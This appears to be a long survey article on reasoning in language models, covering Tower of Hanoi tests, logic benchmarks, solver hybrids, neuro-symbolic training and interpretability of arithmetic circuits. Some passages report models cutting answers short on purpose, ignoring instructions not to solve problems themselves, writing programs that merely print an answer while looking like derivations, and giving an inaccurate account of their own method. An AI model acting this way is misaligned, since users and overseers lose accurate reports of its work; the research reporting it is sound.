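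But a constant error rate doesn't fit Apple's results either. With ten discs, Claude typically made its first mistake after about 100 moves, which suggests an error rate of around 1%. At that rate, it would have solved only 73% of the five-disc puzzles, but it solved nearly all of them. With 12 discs, it sometimes failed before move 50.

This last result is especially strange because the shortest 12-disc solution begins with the same 1,023 moves that solve the ten-disc puzzle. Claude got moves wrong in the 12-disc puzzle that it got right in the ten-disc one. The moves can't have been too hard, so something about the larger puzzle must have changed the model's approach.

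### Objections and a replication

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, blames the design of the tests. The clearest error was in the river crossing puzzle, which has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues counted the models' answers to these unsolvable versions as failures. The instructions for blocks world also asked for the shortest solution, which can be very hard to find, although the checking program accepted any valid one.

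Lawsen also argues that limits on output length constrained the models. A move takes about ten tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room to solve 12 discs but not 13. Lawsen concedes that most models failed before nine discs, well within this limit, but thinks they were cutting their answers short on purpose. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 discs, they nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, although the trials were too few to give a precise success rate.

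In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible river crossings and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs. They reply that output limits can't explain the remaining failures, because with eight discs the first wrong move usually came around move 40 or 50 out of 255. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) supports this. In its Tower of Hanoi tests, models could write up to 30,000 tokens and never reached that limit.

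Shojaee and colleagues also deny that random choices of words caused the failures. R1 solved 18% of the eight-disc puzzles with some randomness, but none when they made it always choose its most probable next token.

They give less weight to the programs because the code for Tower of Hanoi is well known and a model could have memorised it. The objection is fair if the aim is to find out whether the network reasons. It matters much less to someone who wants the right 32,767 moves, since running the program will produce them.

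Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with another reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. To shorten the answers, they asked for only a few moves of Tower of Hanoi at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the model did reasonably well with up to seven discs but its performance collapsed at eight, so long answers were not the whole problem.

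In another version, two copies of the model took turns to move, and they began to struggle at only four discs. They usually followed the rules but went back and forth indefinitely without reaching the goal, because they lacked a plan for solving the puzzle.

The results for river crossing were very different. Gemini had little trouble with two or three pairs and a boat that holds two, although Claude had failed with three pairs. Gemini also reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. These can be solved in 197 crossings by repeating a simple routine, in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat that holds three, where few sequences of moves work. So a reasoning model could repeat a simple routine for nearly 200 moves without a mistake, yet fail at a much shorter puzzle that required more careful planning.

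### A missing rule or accumulated slips

The models Apple tested did no better when given the algorithm, which suggests that their problem was carrying out the rule rather than lacking it. But the algorithms were not very helpful. The one for Tower of Hanoi was recursive, so a model following it had to remember which of many unfinished tasks to return to. The one for checker jumping was a search that tries moves and backs out of dead ends, which left most of the work to the model. *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a reply posted on the Alignment Forum, makes the broader criticism that people interpreting such tests often overlook mundane explanations.

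A better test would give the model a rule that is easy to apply and the exact position to apply it to. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* did this for the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning. Each call gave the model the current position, the previous move and a strategy that depended only on those two things, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. A well-known strategy of this kind alternates between moving the smallest disc one peg along in a fixed direction and making the only legal move of another disc.

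For several models, the error rate per move barely changed as the number of discs grew. This is good evidence that the remaining errors were slips, since a model with the wrong rule would have made more errors in positions that the rule didn't fit.

The system then removed the slips by voting, accepting an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other.

The errors were not perfectly independent. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps, it never got the same step wrong both times, but in the full run one step needed 18 rounds of voting. Unusually long answers were more likely to be wrong, with an error rate of about one in ten for answers of more than 700 tokens. The system therefore discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, which made it less likely that two answers to a step would both be wrong.

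A small language model can apply a rule a million times if something else keeps track of its position. People supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, and the harness stored the position, checked the format and counted the votes. In the terms of the older debate, the network supplied a fairly reliable operation, and external symbols made the whole procedure reliable. The experiment doesn't show that the model could have found the strategy itself, though the researchers note that models often suggest it when asked. The result contrasts with Gemini's failure at eight discs, where the model worked a few moves at a time but had no vote to correct its mistakes and apparently no strategy in its instructions.

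### Logic and depth benchmarks in 2026

*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) estimates models' error rates per step using three tasks, each set at lengths from 5 to 50 steps. In the first, the model follows the contents of a grid as they rotate and swap places. In the second, it tracks seven variables as their values change. In the third, it follows alliances and rivalries among ten agents, where each new relationship can imply others.

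The best estimate of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy per step on the variables task was 98.7%, which predicts 52% accuracy after 50 steps. The measured figure was 55%. It's hard to see how a model without a usable rule could be this accurate after 50 steps.

The alliances task was much harder, and no model consistently got past five steps. Claude's estimated accuracy per step was 86.3%. A constant error rate would therefore give 48% accuracy after five steps and 23% after ten, but the measured figures were 35% and 5%. The steps probably get harder as relationships accumulate, because each new relationship has more consequences to work out.

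Across the three tasks, 14.5% of correct answers followed at least one incorrect reasoning step. Requiring the models to write out their state in more detail did not improve the results.

The other models were Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek's chat model, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B. None of the five ran as a reasoning model, and much stronger models had appeared by the end of 2026. The benchmark therefore measures how quickly an older kind of model loses track, and the limits it found may not apply to current models.

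*HOLogicBench* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on reasoning about rules themselves. In a higher-order problem, a model might have to decide which of two travel policies applies, or what follows when a medical exception modifies one of them, whereas an ordinary logic problem might only require deciding whether a policy allows a first-class ticket. The benchmark has 1,379 such higher-order cases from law and finance, and the proof assistant Isabelle verified the answers.

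Sixteen model configurations averaged 54% accuracy, and the best, GLM-5.3-Flash, reached 66%. Turning on extended reasoning raised MiniMax-M3's accuracy from 50% to 62% but made almost no difference to DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45%, lower than the older DeepSeek-V3.2, which scored 50%. Accuracy was much lower for some kinds of reasoning than for others, but the kinds with lower accuracy also involved more rules. The last column of this table shows the expected accuracy of a model that applies each rule correctly 97% of the time, a figure chosen to fit the results.

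| What the model must do | Average rules per case | Average accuracy | Expected at 97% per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that every policy meets a condition | 7.9 | 81% | 79% |
| Decide how policies relate, such as which overrides which | 7.4 | 79% | 80% |
| Apply a modified policy | 12.0 | 69% | 69% |
| Combine policies | 25.1 | 45% | 47% |
| Select the policy that applies | 25.7 | 44% | 46% |

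The fit is close, although the calculation ignores lucky guesses and differences between models. The last two rows share many of their cases, so they are not independent. Still, the models may do badly on these cases because they have three times as many chances to make a mistake, rather than because they find combining or selecting policies especially difficult.

The test included only two closed models, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash, both of them small. The results therefore don't show how well the strongest models of 2026 handle such problems, and GPT-6 models have appeared since.

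The number of steps in a problem is unlikely to explain all of a model's errors. Hong and colleagues turned problems from seven benchmarks into graphs of variables and the constraints that connect them, then used the graphs to predict which of a model's answers would be correct. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, their best method rated the correct one as more likely to be right about 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the best earlier method. The improvement is modest, but it held on average for all four models, including GPT-6 Luna. Even in newer models, then, errors depend partly on how the constraints in a problem connect its variables.

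## 2023 to 2026: language models joined to solvers and planners

The system that solved the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi used ordinary software to store positions and count votes, but a language model chose every move. In other hybrid systems, a symbolic program does the reasoning. Theorem provers, planners and constraint solvers have existed for decades, and they make no logical mistakes unless they have bugs. However, a person first had to translate each problem into a formal language. By 2023, language models could do much of this translation.

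### Translating a problem for a solver

*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) and *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describe systems that work the same way. A language model translates a problem, such as "Only members can vote. Ana can vote. Is Ana a member?", into logic, and a solver derives what follows.

1. The model translates the first sentence as ∀x (CanVote(x) → Member(x)), which means that anyone who can vote is a member.
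2. It translates the second as CanVote(Ana), and the statement to be tested as Member(Ana).
3. The solver assumes that Ana is not a member. By the first formula she then can't vote, which contradicts the second.
4. Because the assumption leads to a contradiction, the solver answers "true".

Now suppose the model gets the arrow backwards and writes Member(x) → CanVote(x), which means that all members can vote. If the problem also mentions that Ben is a member, the solver will prove that Ben can vote. Every step of the proof is valid, but the original sentence allows for members who can't vote, such as children. In a similar example from Pan and colleagues, GPT-4 confused "below" with "above" and gave the solver an incorrect constraint, Dan > Eve.

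Other translations lose information. Olausson and colleagues describe a problem in which any person who reads a book gains knowledge, and Harry reads *Walden*. GPT-4's formulas never stated that Harry is a person, so the prover answered "uncertain". In another problem, the model turned "Nazi German politician" into a single predicate, so the prover could no longer conclude that the man was German. Such gaps make LINC answer "uncertain" too often. When it answered "true" or "false", it was right more often than a chain of thought, but it missed more of the cases where one of those was the right answer.

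Logic-LM and LINC both try to catch bad translations. Logic-LM sends the solver's error messages back to the model, which then revises its formulas. This fixes syntax errors but misses a reversed implication, which produces no error message. LINC takes ten translations and uses the most common answer, which helps only if the model doesn't make the same mistake in most of them.

### What the solver added

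The table gives Pan and colleagues' results for GPT-4 as percentages, before any revision of the formulas. A computer generated the problems in PrOntoQA and ProofWriter, while people wrote those in FOLIO and AR-LSAT, which comes from the American law school admission test.

| Test | Chain of thought | Logic-LM | Translations that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 98.8 | 83.2 | 100 |
| ProofWriter | 68.1 | 79.7 | 99.0 |
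| LogicalDeduction (putting objects in order) | 75.3 | 87.6 | 100 |
| FOLIO | 70.6 | 78.9 | 79.9 |
| AR-LSAT | 35.1 | 43.0 | 32.6 |

The solver usually helped, especially with long deductions. On ProofWriter, Logic-LM's lead over chain of thought grew from 7.1% on problems that needed no inference steps to 39.4% on those that needed the most. On PrOntoQA, the solver could run every translation, but about one answer in six was still wrong. The solver's steps were exact, so nearly all of these errors must have come from valid formulas that misstated the problem. On the law test AR-LSAT, two-thirds of the translations didn't run. Logic-LM fell back on chain of thought in those cases, so it produced most of its answers on that test without the solver.

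LINC's results were similarly uneven. With GPT-4 it reached 98.3% on ProofWriter, 26 points above chain of thought. On FOLIO it scored 72.5% to chain of thought's 75.3%, a difference that chance could explain. Translating into logic is easy for short, regular, computer-generated sentences like ProofWriter's, but much harder for sentences written by people, like FOLIO's.

Neither study let the unaided model write and run code, so both compared a model that had a tool with one that had none. As a control, Olausson and colleagues also had the model write the formulas and then judge for itself what followed from them. This was no better than answering directly, so formal notation alone didn't help, and the gains came from running it on an exact tool. That tool need not be a logic engine. A Python interpreter is exact too, and a fairer comparison would have been with the same model using Python.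 Pan and colleagues thought ordinary programs suited arithmetic better than logic, where one has to try out hypotheses and eliminate possibilities, but three years later models could write programs that do this.

### Models that solve the problem anyway

In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) gave three reasoning models scheduling problems, logic-grid puzzles and block-stacking puzzles. They told the models to write a program that would find the answer, and not to solve the problem in their chain of thought. Some programs were in Python, where the model has to devise the search itself. Others were in a language for a constraint solver or planner, which does the searching.

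The models mostly solved the problems anyway. In 85% of 2,000 chains of thought, they tried out or eliminated possible values for the answer, which took up 24% of all the reasoning tokens. They did this more often when the program was in Python.

Usually this was only wasteful, because the program worked out the answer again from scratch. But 9% of the programs that ran took some or all of the answer from the chain of thought. In 47 cases the program just printed it. Such a program looks like a formal derivation but is no more reliable than the chain of thought it came from. When the answer in the chain of thought was wrong, all 19 programs that printed it were wrong too, while 32% of the 84 programs that searched independently got the right answer.

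A warning in the instructions reduced the unwanted solving by only about a quarter. Amonkar and colleagues had more success when they replaced names and times with placeholders such as Person1 and T1, and supplied the real values only when the program ran. This cut the tokens spent on solving by 97% without reducing accuracy. With placeholders, the model must write a rule that works for whatever values fill them, which is what defenders of symbolic reasoning have long wanted.

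The study also weakens the case for solvers on problems of this size. When a chain of thought reached a complete, checkable answer, that answer was wrong only 2% to 13% of the time, depending on the model. In 2023 the solver did something that GPT-4 often couldn't, but by late 2026 it served, for many of these puzzles, as a check on an answer the model could reach without it.

### A network that advises a prover

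A network can also make suggestions to a prover instead of translating for it. *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* (Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki, 2025), presented at the KR conference in 2026, tested this on syllogisms. Each problem has about 40 statements, such as "No wugs are blips", that link two made-up words by "all", "no", "some" or "some ... not". A language model suggests which statements are needed to prove a given conclusion, and may also suggest a contradiction to aim for. The prover first looks for a proof that uses only those statements, and if it finds none, it searches the full set. A bad suggestion therefore slows the search but can't produce a wrong answer.

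The researchers trained two models, the small FLAN-T5 and the larger GPT-4o mini. To test generalisation, they left either the shortest or the longest chains of "all" statements out of the training data. The table shows how often the models picked exactly the right statements.

| Model | Short chains, in training | Short chains, left out | Long chains, in training | Long chains, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
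| FLAN-T5 | 99% | 84% | 79% | 80% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 76% | 83% | 82% |

Leaving out the short chains made a difference, while leaving out the long ones made almost none. One would expect the reverse from a reasoner that applies rules, because anyone who can get from "all a are b, all b are c, all c are d" to "all a are d" has already drawn the shorter conclusion that all a are c. For GPT-4o mini, the gap is smaller than it looks, because the model often chose the right statements plus about five unnecessary ones. Counting these choices as correct, as a prover could, adds nine points. In other cases the models made up statements that weren't in the problem.

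With this imperfect help, the prover needed about 250 steps for a typical proof instead of about 500,000. Even with models that had never seen short chains, it needed only 500 to 1,300. But the prover was deliberately basic and tried combinations more or less blindly. Finding a chain from a to d is like finding a route on a map with 40 roads, which a standard route-finding algorithm could do in few steps without a neural network. The design is more useful in mathematics, where no quick method exists and where Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof use it.

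### Logic that a network can learn from

In the systems described so far, the network and the logic are separate programs. A third family builds the logic into training. Gradient descent needs quantities that change smoothly, so these systems replace "true" and "false" with numbers between 0 and 1.

A Logic Tensor Network represents each object as a vector and uses a small neural network for each predicate to compute how true the predicate is of that object, from 0 to 1. Designers write rules, and training adjusts the networks to make the rules as true as possible. One common formula for the truth of "A and B" is max(0, a + b − 1), where a and b are the degrees to which A and B are true. If "this is a cat" is true to degree 0.9 and "this is black" to degree 0.8, then "this is a black cat" is true to degree 0.7. The formula works poorly for long conjunctions, since combining ten statements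 that are each true to degree 0.9 gives a conjunction of degree 0.

Other systems treat the numbers as probabilities, as Belle and Marcus (2026) explain in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, a survey and defence of hybrids. One such system, DeepProbLog, can learn to read handwritten digits from examples labelled only with the sum of each pair. Suppose a pair adds up to 1. The network gives the first digit a probability of 0.6 of being 0 and 0.4 of being 1, and the second digit 0.3 of being 0 and 0.7 of being 1. The probability of the right total is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. Training raises this probability, and the network gradually learns to tell the digits apart. Differentiable inductive logic programming instead learns the rules themselves, by giving every candidate rule a weight and adjusting the weights until the conclusions fit the examples.

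A network trained in this way can satisfy a rule without learning what its symbols mean. Marra and colleagues give the example of a network given three digits and only the rule that the first two add up to the third. It can satisfy the rule by labelling every digit 0, because 0 + 0 = 0. A driving system that must stop for red lights and pedestrians may learn to classify pedestrians as red lights. It will still stop when it should, but if someone reuses it in an ambulance, which is allowed to cross red lights, it may not stop for pedestrians.

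Getting the symbols right may not be enough either. Researchers call the link between a symbol and what it stands for, such as "7" and pictures of a seven, *grounding*, and many have assumed that once a system has grounded its symbols, reasoning will follow. Shahid and Rothe (2026), in *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, tested this on pictures of number puzzles such as Sudoku. One Logic Tensor Network went from the picture to the full solution in a single step. Another, which they call iterative, revised its predictions for the cells many times, each time making them fit the rules better, and training rewarded it for getting closer to the solution at every step. Both recognised about 95% of the digits they had trained on.

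| Change from training to test | Single step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|
| Digits 5 to 9 instead of 0 to 4 | 8% | 62% |
| New arithmetic rules | 22% | 52% |
| Harder puzzles that need longer deductions | 4% | 36% |

Shahid and Rothe conclude that reasoning is a separate ability that needs its own training objective. The experiment shows that recognising digits isn't enough, but it is less clear what made the difference, because the iterative system had both a different objective and many more computing steps. Its designers also supplied the rules, and added the new arithmetic ones at test time. A third version, which received perfect symbols instead of pictures, solved fewer puzzles than the one that had to read the pictures. Shahid and Rothe suspect that coping with uncertain input made the reasoning more robust.

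### A robot arm and the Tower of Hanoi

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Tufts University, compared a hybrid robot controller with a purely neural one. Each controlled a simulated arm that played the Tower of Hanoi with numbered blocks. The neural controller was π0, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. The hybrid used a classical planner to choose the moves and small neural networks to carry them out. The planner worked from a description of what each action requires and what it changes.

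The researchers also tested a version of π0 that received a correct plan, one instruction at a time. The "expected" rows in the table show how often each system would succeed if every move were as likely to fail as a single move on its own.

| | π0 alone | π0 with a correct plan | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 87% | 60% | 99% |
| Three blocks (7 moves) | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Expected for 7 moves | 38% | 3% | 93% |
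| Four blocks (15 moves), not in training | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Expected for 15 moves | 12% | about 0% | 86% |
| Energy used in training (megajoules) | 68.5 | 64.9 | 0.85 |

On three blocks, motor errors alone would produce scores close to these. The match is partly luck, since π0 tended either to fail early or to finish. But Duggan and colleagues also report that most failures came from imprecise movements, such as missed grasps, rather than wrong choices of move. The version with a perfect plan never completed the puzzle. Most of the hybrid's advantage on three blocks therefore came from better motor control, which is neural in both systems.

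With four blocks, the correct first move is to put the top block in the middle, but π0 moved it to the right, as it would have with three blocks. It did this even when the instruction named the middle. The planner couldn't fix this failure to generalise, because the network didn't reliably follow the plan.

The two systems were also trained differently. π0 learned from 300 demonstrations, half of them complete games, and had to infer the rules. The hybrid learned from only 50, all of single stacking moves, and derived its own planning rules. But people had labelled its data, which also recorded which moves could follow which, and its designers had given it a planner, an object detector and a separate controller for each kind of action.

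GPT-5, shown pictures of the start and the goal and told the rules, wrote an optimal plan 84% of the time and an invalid one the other 16%. No neural system in the study was allowed to write code, although language models had been able to write a correct program for this puzzle since at least 2025. Such a program would have given the right moves every time.

In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus goes too far in treating the result as vindication of Apple's study of reasoning models. The models in that study had no robot arm to control and failed at choosing moves, whereas π0 mostly failed at carrying them out. Marcus concedes that the hybrid was "purpose-built" and that a general system would have to work out for itself what each situation requires.

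A fairer test adds a planner to a robot model and changes nothing else. *SkipVLA* (2026) did this with two newer models, π0.5 and MolmoAct2, on three pick-and-place tasks with a real robot. The planner took over some of the steps, and the combination did better than the robot model alone on every task. It also cut the energy used per successful trial by 29.1% for π0.5 and 52.4% for MolmoAct2. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a similar way to divide the work in longer household-style tasks. A vision-language model explores and describes the scene, and explicit rules then determine which actions are possible, so the model doesn't need to work this out again at every step.

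### Belle and Marcus's case for hybrids

Belle and Marcus argue that hybrids are the most promising path to reliable AI, and perhaps the only one. Neural networks need a great deal of data, can't easily absorb expert knowledge, and may break even clearly stated constraints. They also do worse when conditions differ from their training data. Logic is strong in these areas. Replacing one name with another never changes whether an argument is valid, yet small changes of this kind have caused language models to make mistakes. Belle and Marcus infer that a solver separate from the language model is unavoidable. They call hybrids "likely necessary" for progress, though not sufficient.

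Much of Belle and Marcus's evidence about language models is from 2025 or earlier, and it shows that those models were unreliable, not that neural networks must be. Their argument also depends heavily on what counts as a hybrid. They include language models that run code, and mention only in a footnote that people disagree about whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a logic solver. If it does, nearly every leading AI system is already a hybrid, and Belle and Marcus are right about where the field was going. But developers made these hybrids by giving a general-purpose network some tools. They didn't have to build variables or rules into the network, which is what the older argument for symbols demanded.

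### Who supplies the knowledge

Critics can point out that hybrids tend to win where their designers already know which rules apply, which is the hardest question. Vargas Guzmán and colleagues gave their prover a complete set of rules for syllogisms. Pan and colleagues had four solvers and chose the suitable one for each test in advance. By Chollet's standard, much of the generalisation in these cases belongs to the developers rather than the system.

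This is a fair complaint about hybrids as models of intelligence, but it has less force in engineering, where people often know the rules. A bank, for instance, doesn't want its software to have to work out tax law from examples.

However, most areas of life have no written set of rules. Belle and Marcus themselves list the lack of complete knowledge "in almost all applications" among the reasons that purely logical AI struggled. In *Robots that Learn to Solve Symbolic Novelties with Self-Generated RL Simulations*, Thierauf and Scheutz likewise say that a robot's symbolic system needs a predetermined set of facts and struggles with anything new. Scheutz also worked on the Tufts hybrid, so he is not opposed to symbolic methods. Researchers now use neural networks for some of the encoding. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision Language Programs* (2026) replaces the rigid, specialised vision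 modules of earlier hybrids with a general vision-language model, and builds programs from the model's descriptions of images. These programs did better than asking the model directly, but their conclusions still depend on how reliably the model describes the images.

### The argument from scale

Sutton's history of AI suggests that hand-built structure helps for a while and then loses to general methods with more computation. Systems that train a network and a logic together look especially vulnerable to this. Stein, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Programming in the Age of Foundation Models*, find that problems of scale and training limit such systems to simplistic tasks. One reason is that calculating probabilities exactly requires considering every combination of symbols that could explain the data, and ten handwritten digits already have ten billion combinations. Marra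 and colleagues, who favour hybrids, accept that the amount of computation is a central challenge but point to approximate methods that avoid much of it. They present better generalisation as a hypothesis, with encouraging results so far in structured tasks such as sorting and adding longer numbers.

The argument has much less force against a language model that calls a solver, because this hybrid improves as the model does. In Pan and colleagues' tests, the share of law school problems that the model could translate into logic the solver could run rose from 11% with GPT-3.5 to 33% with GPT-4. A solver is also a general method that uses computation to search for answers, so Sutton's essay could equally support using one.

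Scale reduces how often a model needs the solver. In Pan and colleagues' ProofWriter test, chain of thought alone scored 48% with GPT-3.5 and 68% with GPT-4, and the reasoning models of 2026 solved most of their puzzles themselves despite instructions not to. But solving in prose takes much more work as problems grow. Models used 532 tokens per puzzle to solve the smallest third of Amonkar and colleagues' logic grids this way, and 4,148 for the largest third. Those grids have at most a few dozen unknowns, while Marra and colleagues note that some solvers can handle problems with millions.

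## 2022 to 2026: symbol-like mechanisms found inside trained networks

A language model that completes "blick dax" with "blick" may have bound the words to roles and applied a rule, or it may have reached the answer another way, and a test score rarely shows which. Researchers have therefore examined networks' weights and internal activity to try to work out how they reach their answers. If networks that generalise well contain symbol-like mechanisms that nobody designed, this counts against the claim that symbols must be built in and gives some support to the claim that networks need to learn them.

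### How to test for a mechanism

Each transformer layer has two parts. One contains several attention *heads*, each with its own way of matching positions. The other consists of neurons that process each position separately. Both parts add their results to each position's vector, which later layers use.

Researchers may be able to work out the sum of two numbers from the vectors in a network's middle layer even if the network doesn't use that information. *Activation patching* tests whether it does. Researchers record the network's activity on one problem, copy a chosen piece of it into a run on another problem, and see whether the answer changes as their theory predicts.

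For example, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues recorded the output of a single attention head or layer of neurons while a model worked on "21 + 17 =", and inserted it while the model worked on "226 − 68 =". If this made the correct answer, 158, less likely, or the answer to the first problem, 38, more likely, that component helped to produce the answer. In a related test called *ablation*, researchers replace a component's activity with its average over many problems, which removes whatever was specific to the current problem, and measure how much worse the model does.

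### Addition on a clock

The clearest case of a network learning a general algorithm comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where counting starts again at 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on pairs it had not been trained on. Its accuracy on those pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*, and first reported it in 2022.

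Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to represent numbers as angles, like positions on a clock with 113 hours. Each hour is about 3.19 degrees, so 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 20 is at 63.7 degrees. Their sum is 382.3 degrees, which is a full turn plus 22.3 degrees and so lands on 7. The network adds the angles using trigonometric identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. It scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum, which is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others.

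On a single clock, the wrong answer 8 would score 0.998, almost as much as the right answer, 7. The network separates them by using five clocks, on which each number is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as far round as on the single clock. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the numbers next to it score about −2.

When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the network, its performance fell to chance. Removing all the others slightly improved it. They also used the frequencies to track how the network changed during training. The network first memorised the training pairs, then gradually built the clocks while still relying on memory. Finally, weight decay, a pressure towards smaller weights, removed the memorised answers. The sudden jump in accuracy came in this last phase, when the network had already learned the general method. Without such a pressure, the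 networks did not grok. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains mathematically how training produces these circular representations from random starting weights in two-layer networks.

Ordinary training can find a general algorithm that nobody built in, but such an algorithm is not necessarily symbolic. This one combines angles rather than moving discrete parts between roles. Its generality is also limited. The test pairs were new combinations of familiar numbers, and the network would have no learned angle for a number it had never seen. Training can also find other solutions. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which changing the training settings led networks to qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task.

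### How language models add

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. Nikankin and colleagues studied four models and found a set of components in one of them, Llama3-8B, that accounted for 96% of its performance on simple arithmetic. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for the task.

Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. One was active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, so for "226 − 68 =" it made 158 and every other number in that range slightly more likely. Other neurons might respond when both numbers are odd, or when one of them falls in a certain range. Each slightly boosts the answers that fit its pattern, and the right answer gets the most boosts. Nikankin and colleagues could classify 91% of the most important neurons this way, and called the result a "bag of heuristics". The heuristics already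 explained most of the model's behaviour early in training. They found no late switch from memory to a general algorithm like the one seen in the network that learned modular addition.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found something similar in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses what is in effect a memorised table to find that 6 + 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Its explanation probably came from descriptions of addition in its training data, not from access to its own working.

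The model also used the entry for 6 + 9 outside explicit sums. The entry was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict when an observation would end, and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. Volume numbers count up from 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the entry for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. A memorised fact can therefore work a little like a subroutine that other parts of the network use.

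*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found more extensive reuse in Llama-3.1-8B. To answer "what month is six months after August?", the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. It uses the same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer, for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Copying activity from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February", and copying in the other direction tended to make it answer 14. Some of the model's mistakes came from converting the sum back into a month. Patching showed that it had computed the right sum for 63% of the questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October.

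These neurons also use circles. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the same work by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes the model as representing a number by its remainders. For 6 + 8, one group of neurons indicates that the sum is even, another indicates that it leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, and a third indicates that it ends in 4. Larger circles give its approximate size. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) likewise propose that three mid-sized language models add by a clock-like method. However, the evidence has a gap, because Feucht and colleagues had to use ten times the natural strength to control the month by moving the model's activity around these circles. Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete".

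The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A neuron that responds when a sum leaves a remainder of 4 looks like a rule of thumb on its own, but a set of such neurons covering every remainder amounts to an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models have circular representations but regard them as only part of a more complex mechanism. This seems fair, since their study also covered multiplication and division. On either account, the method differs from the column-by-column procedure that people use for numbers of any length. Llama 3 receives each number up to 1,000 as a single token but a thirty-digit number as several, so adding numbers that long requires a further procedure for lining up the tokens and carrying between them.

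### How Llama completes the ABA pattern

Numbers are so regular that a network can do a lot of arithmetic without variables. The ABA task uses random words, which lack this regularity. Yang and colleagues found that Llama3-70B completed 95% of their patterns correctly after two examples, then looked for the attention heads responsible.

With "cat dog cat", "sun cup sun" and "blick dax", the process they propose has three steps:

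1. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* compare the last word of each example with the words before it. The last "cat" matches the first word, so these heads mark it with the role A. What they pass on is the position of the match, not the word "cat".
2. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* work at the end of the text, where the next word has to go. They collect the roles of the last words in the two examples, which are both A, and predict that A comes next.
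3. In later layers, *retrieval heads* find the word in the incomplete example that has the role A, which is "blick", and the model writes it.

Yang and colleagues tested this with an ingenious form of patching. They compared runs such as these:

| | Examples | Incomplete example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA run | cat dog cat, sun cup sun | blick dax | blick |
| ABB run | dog cat cat, cup sun sun | dax blick | blick |

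Both runs have the same right answer and the same last word in each example, but the repeated word comes first in the ABA run and second in the ABB run. If a head represents words, copying its activity from the ABB run into the ABA run should change nothing. If it represents roles, the model should now favour the word in role B of the ABA run, which is "dax". The model did favour "dax" when the copied activity came from certain heads in the early and middle layers.

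To find the retrieval heads, Yang and colleagues kept the examples the same and changed only the order of the incomplete pair, from "blick dax" to "dax blick". Copying activity from one run to the other should transfer the answer itself, and in later layers it did. When they removed the most important heads of any of the three types, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. They had to remove almost all the other heads in the same layers to get the same effect.

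The symbolic heads were mostly different from ordinary induction heads, with a correlation of only 0.13 between the two scores. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever came after it, are a simpler mechanism that might have explained the result.

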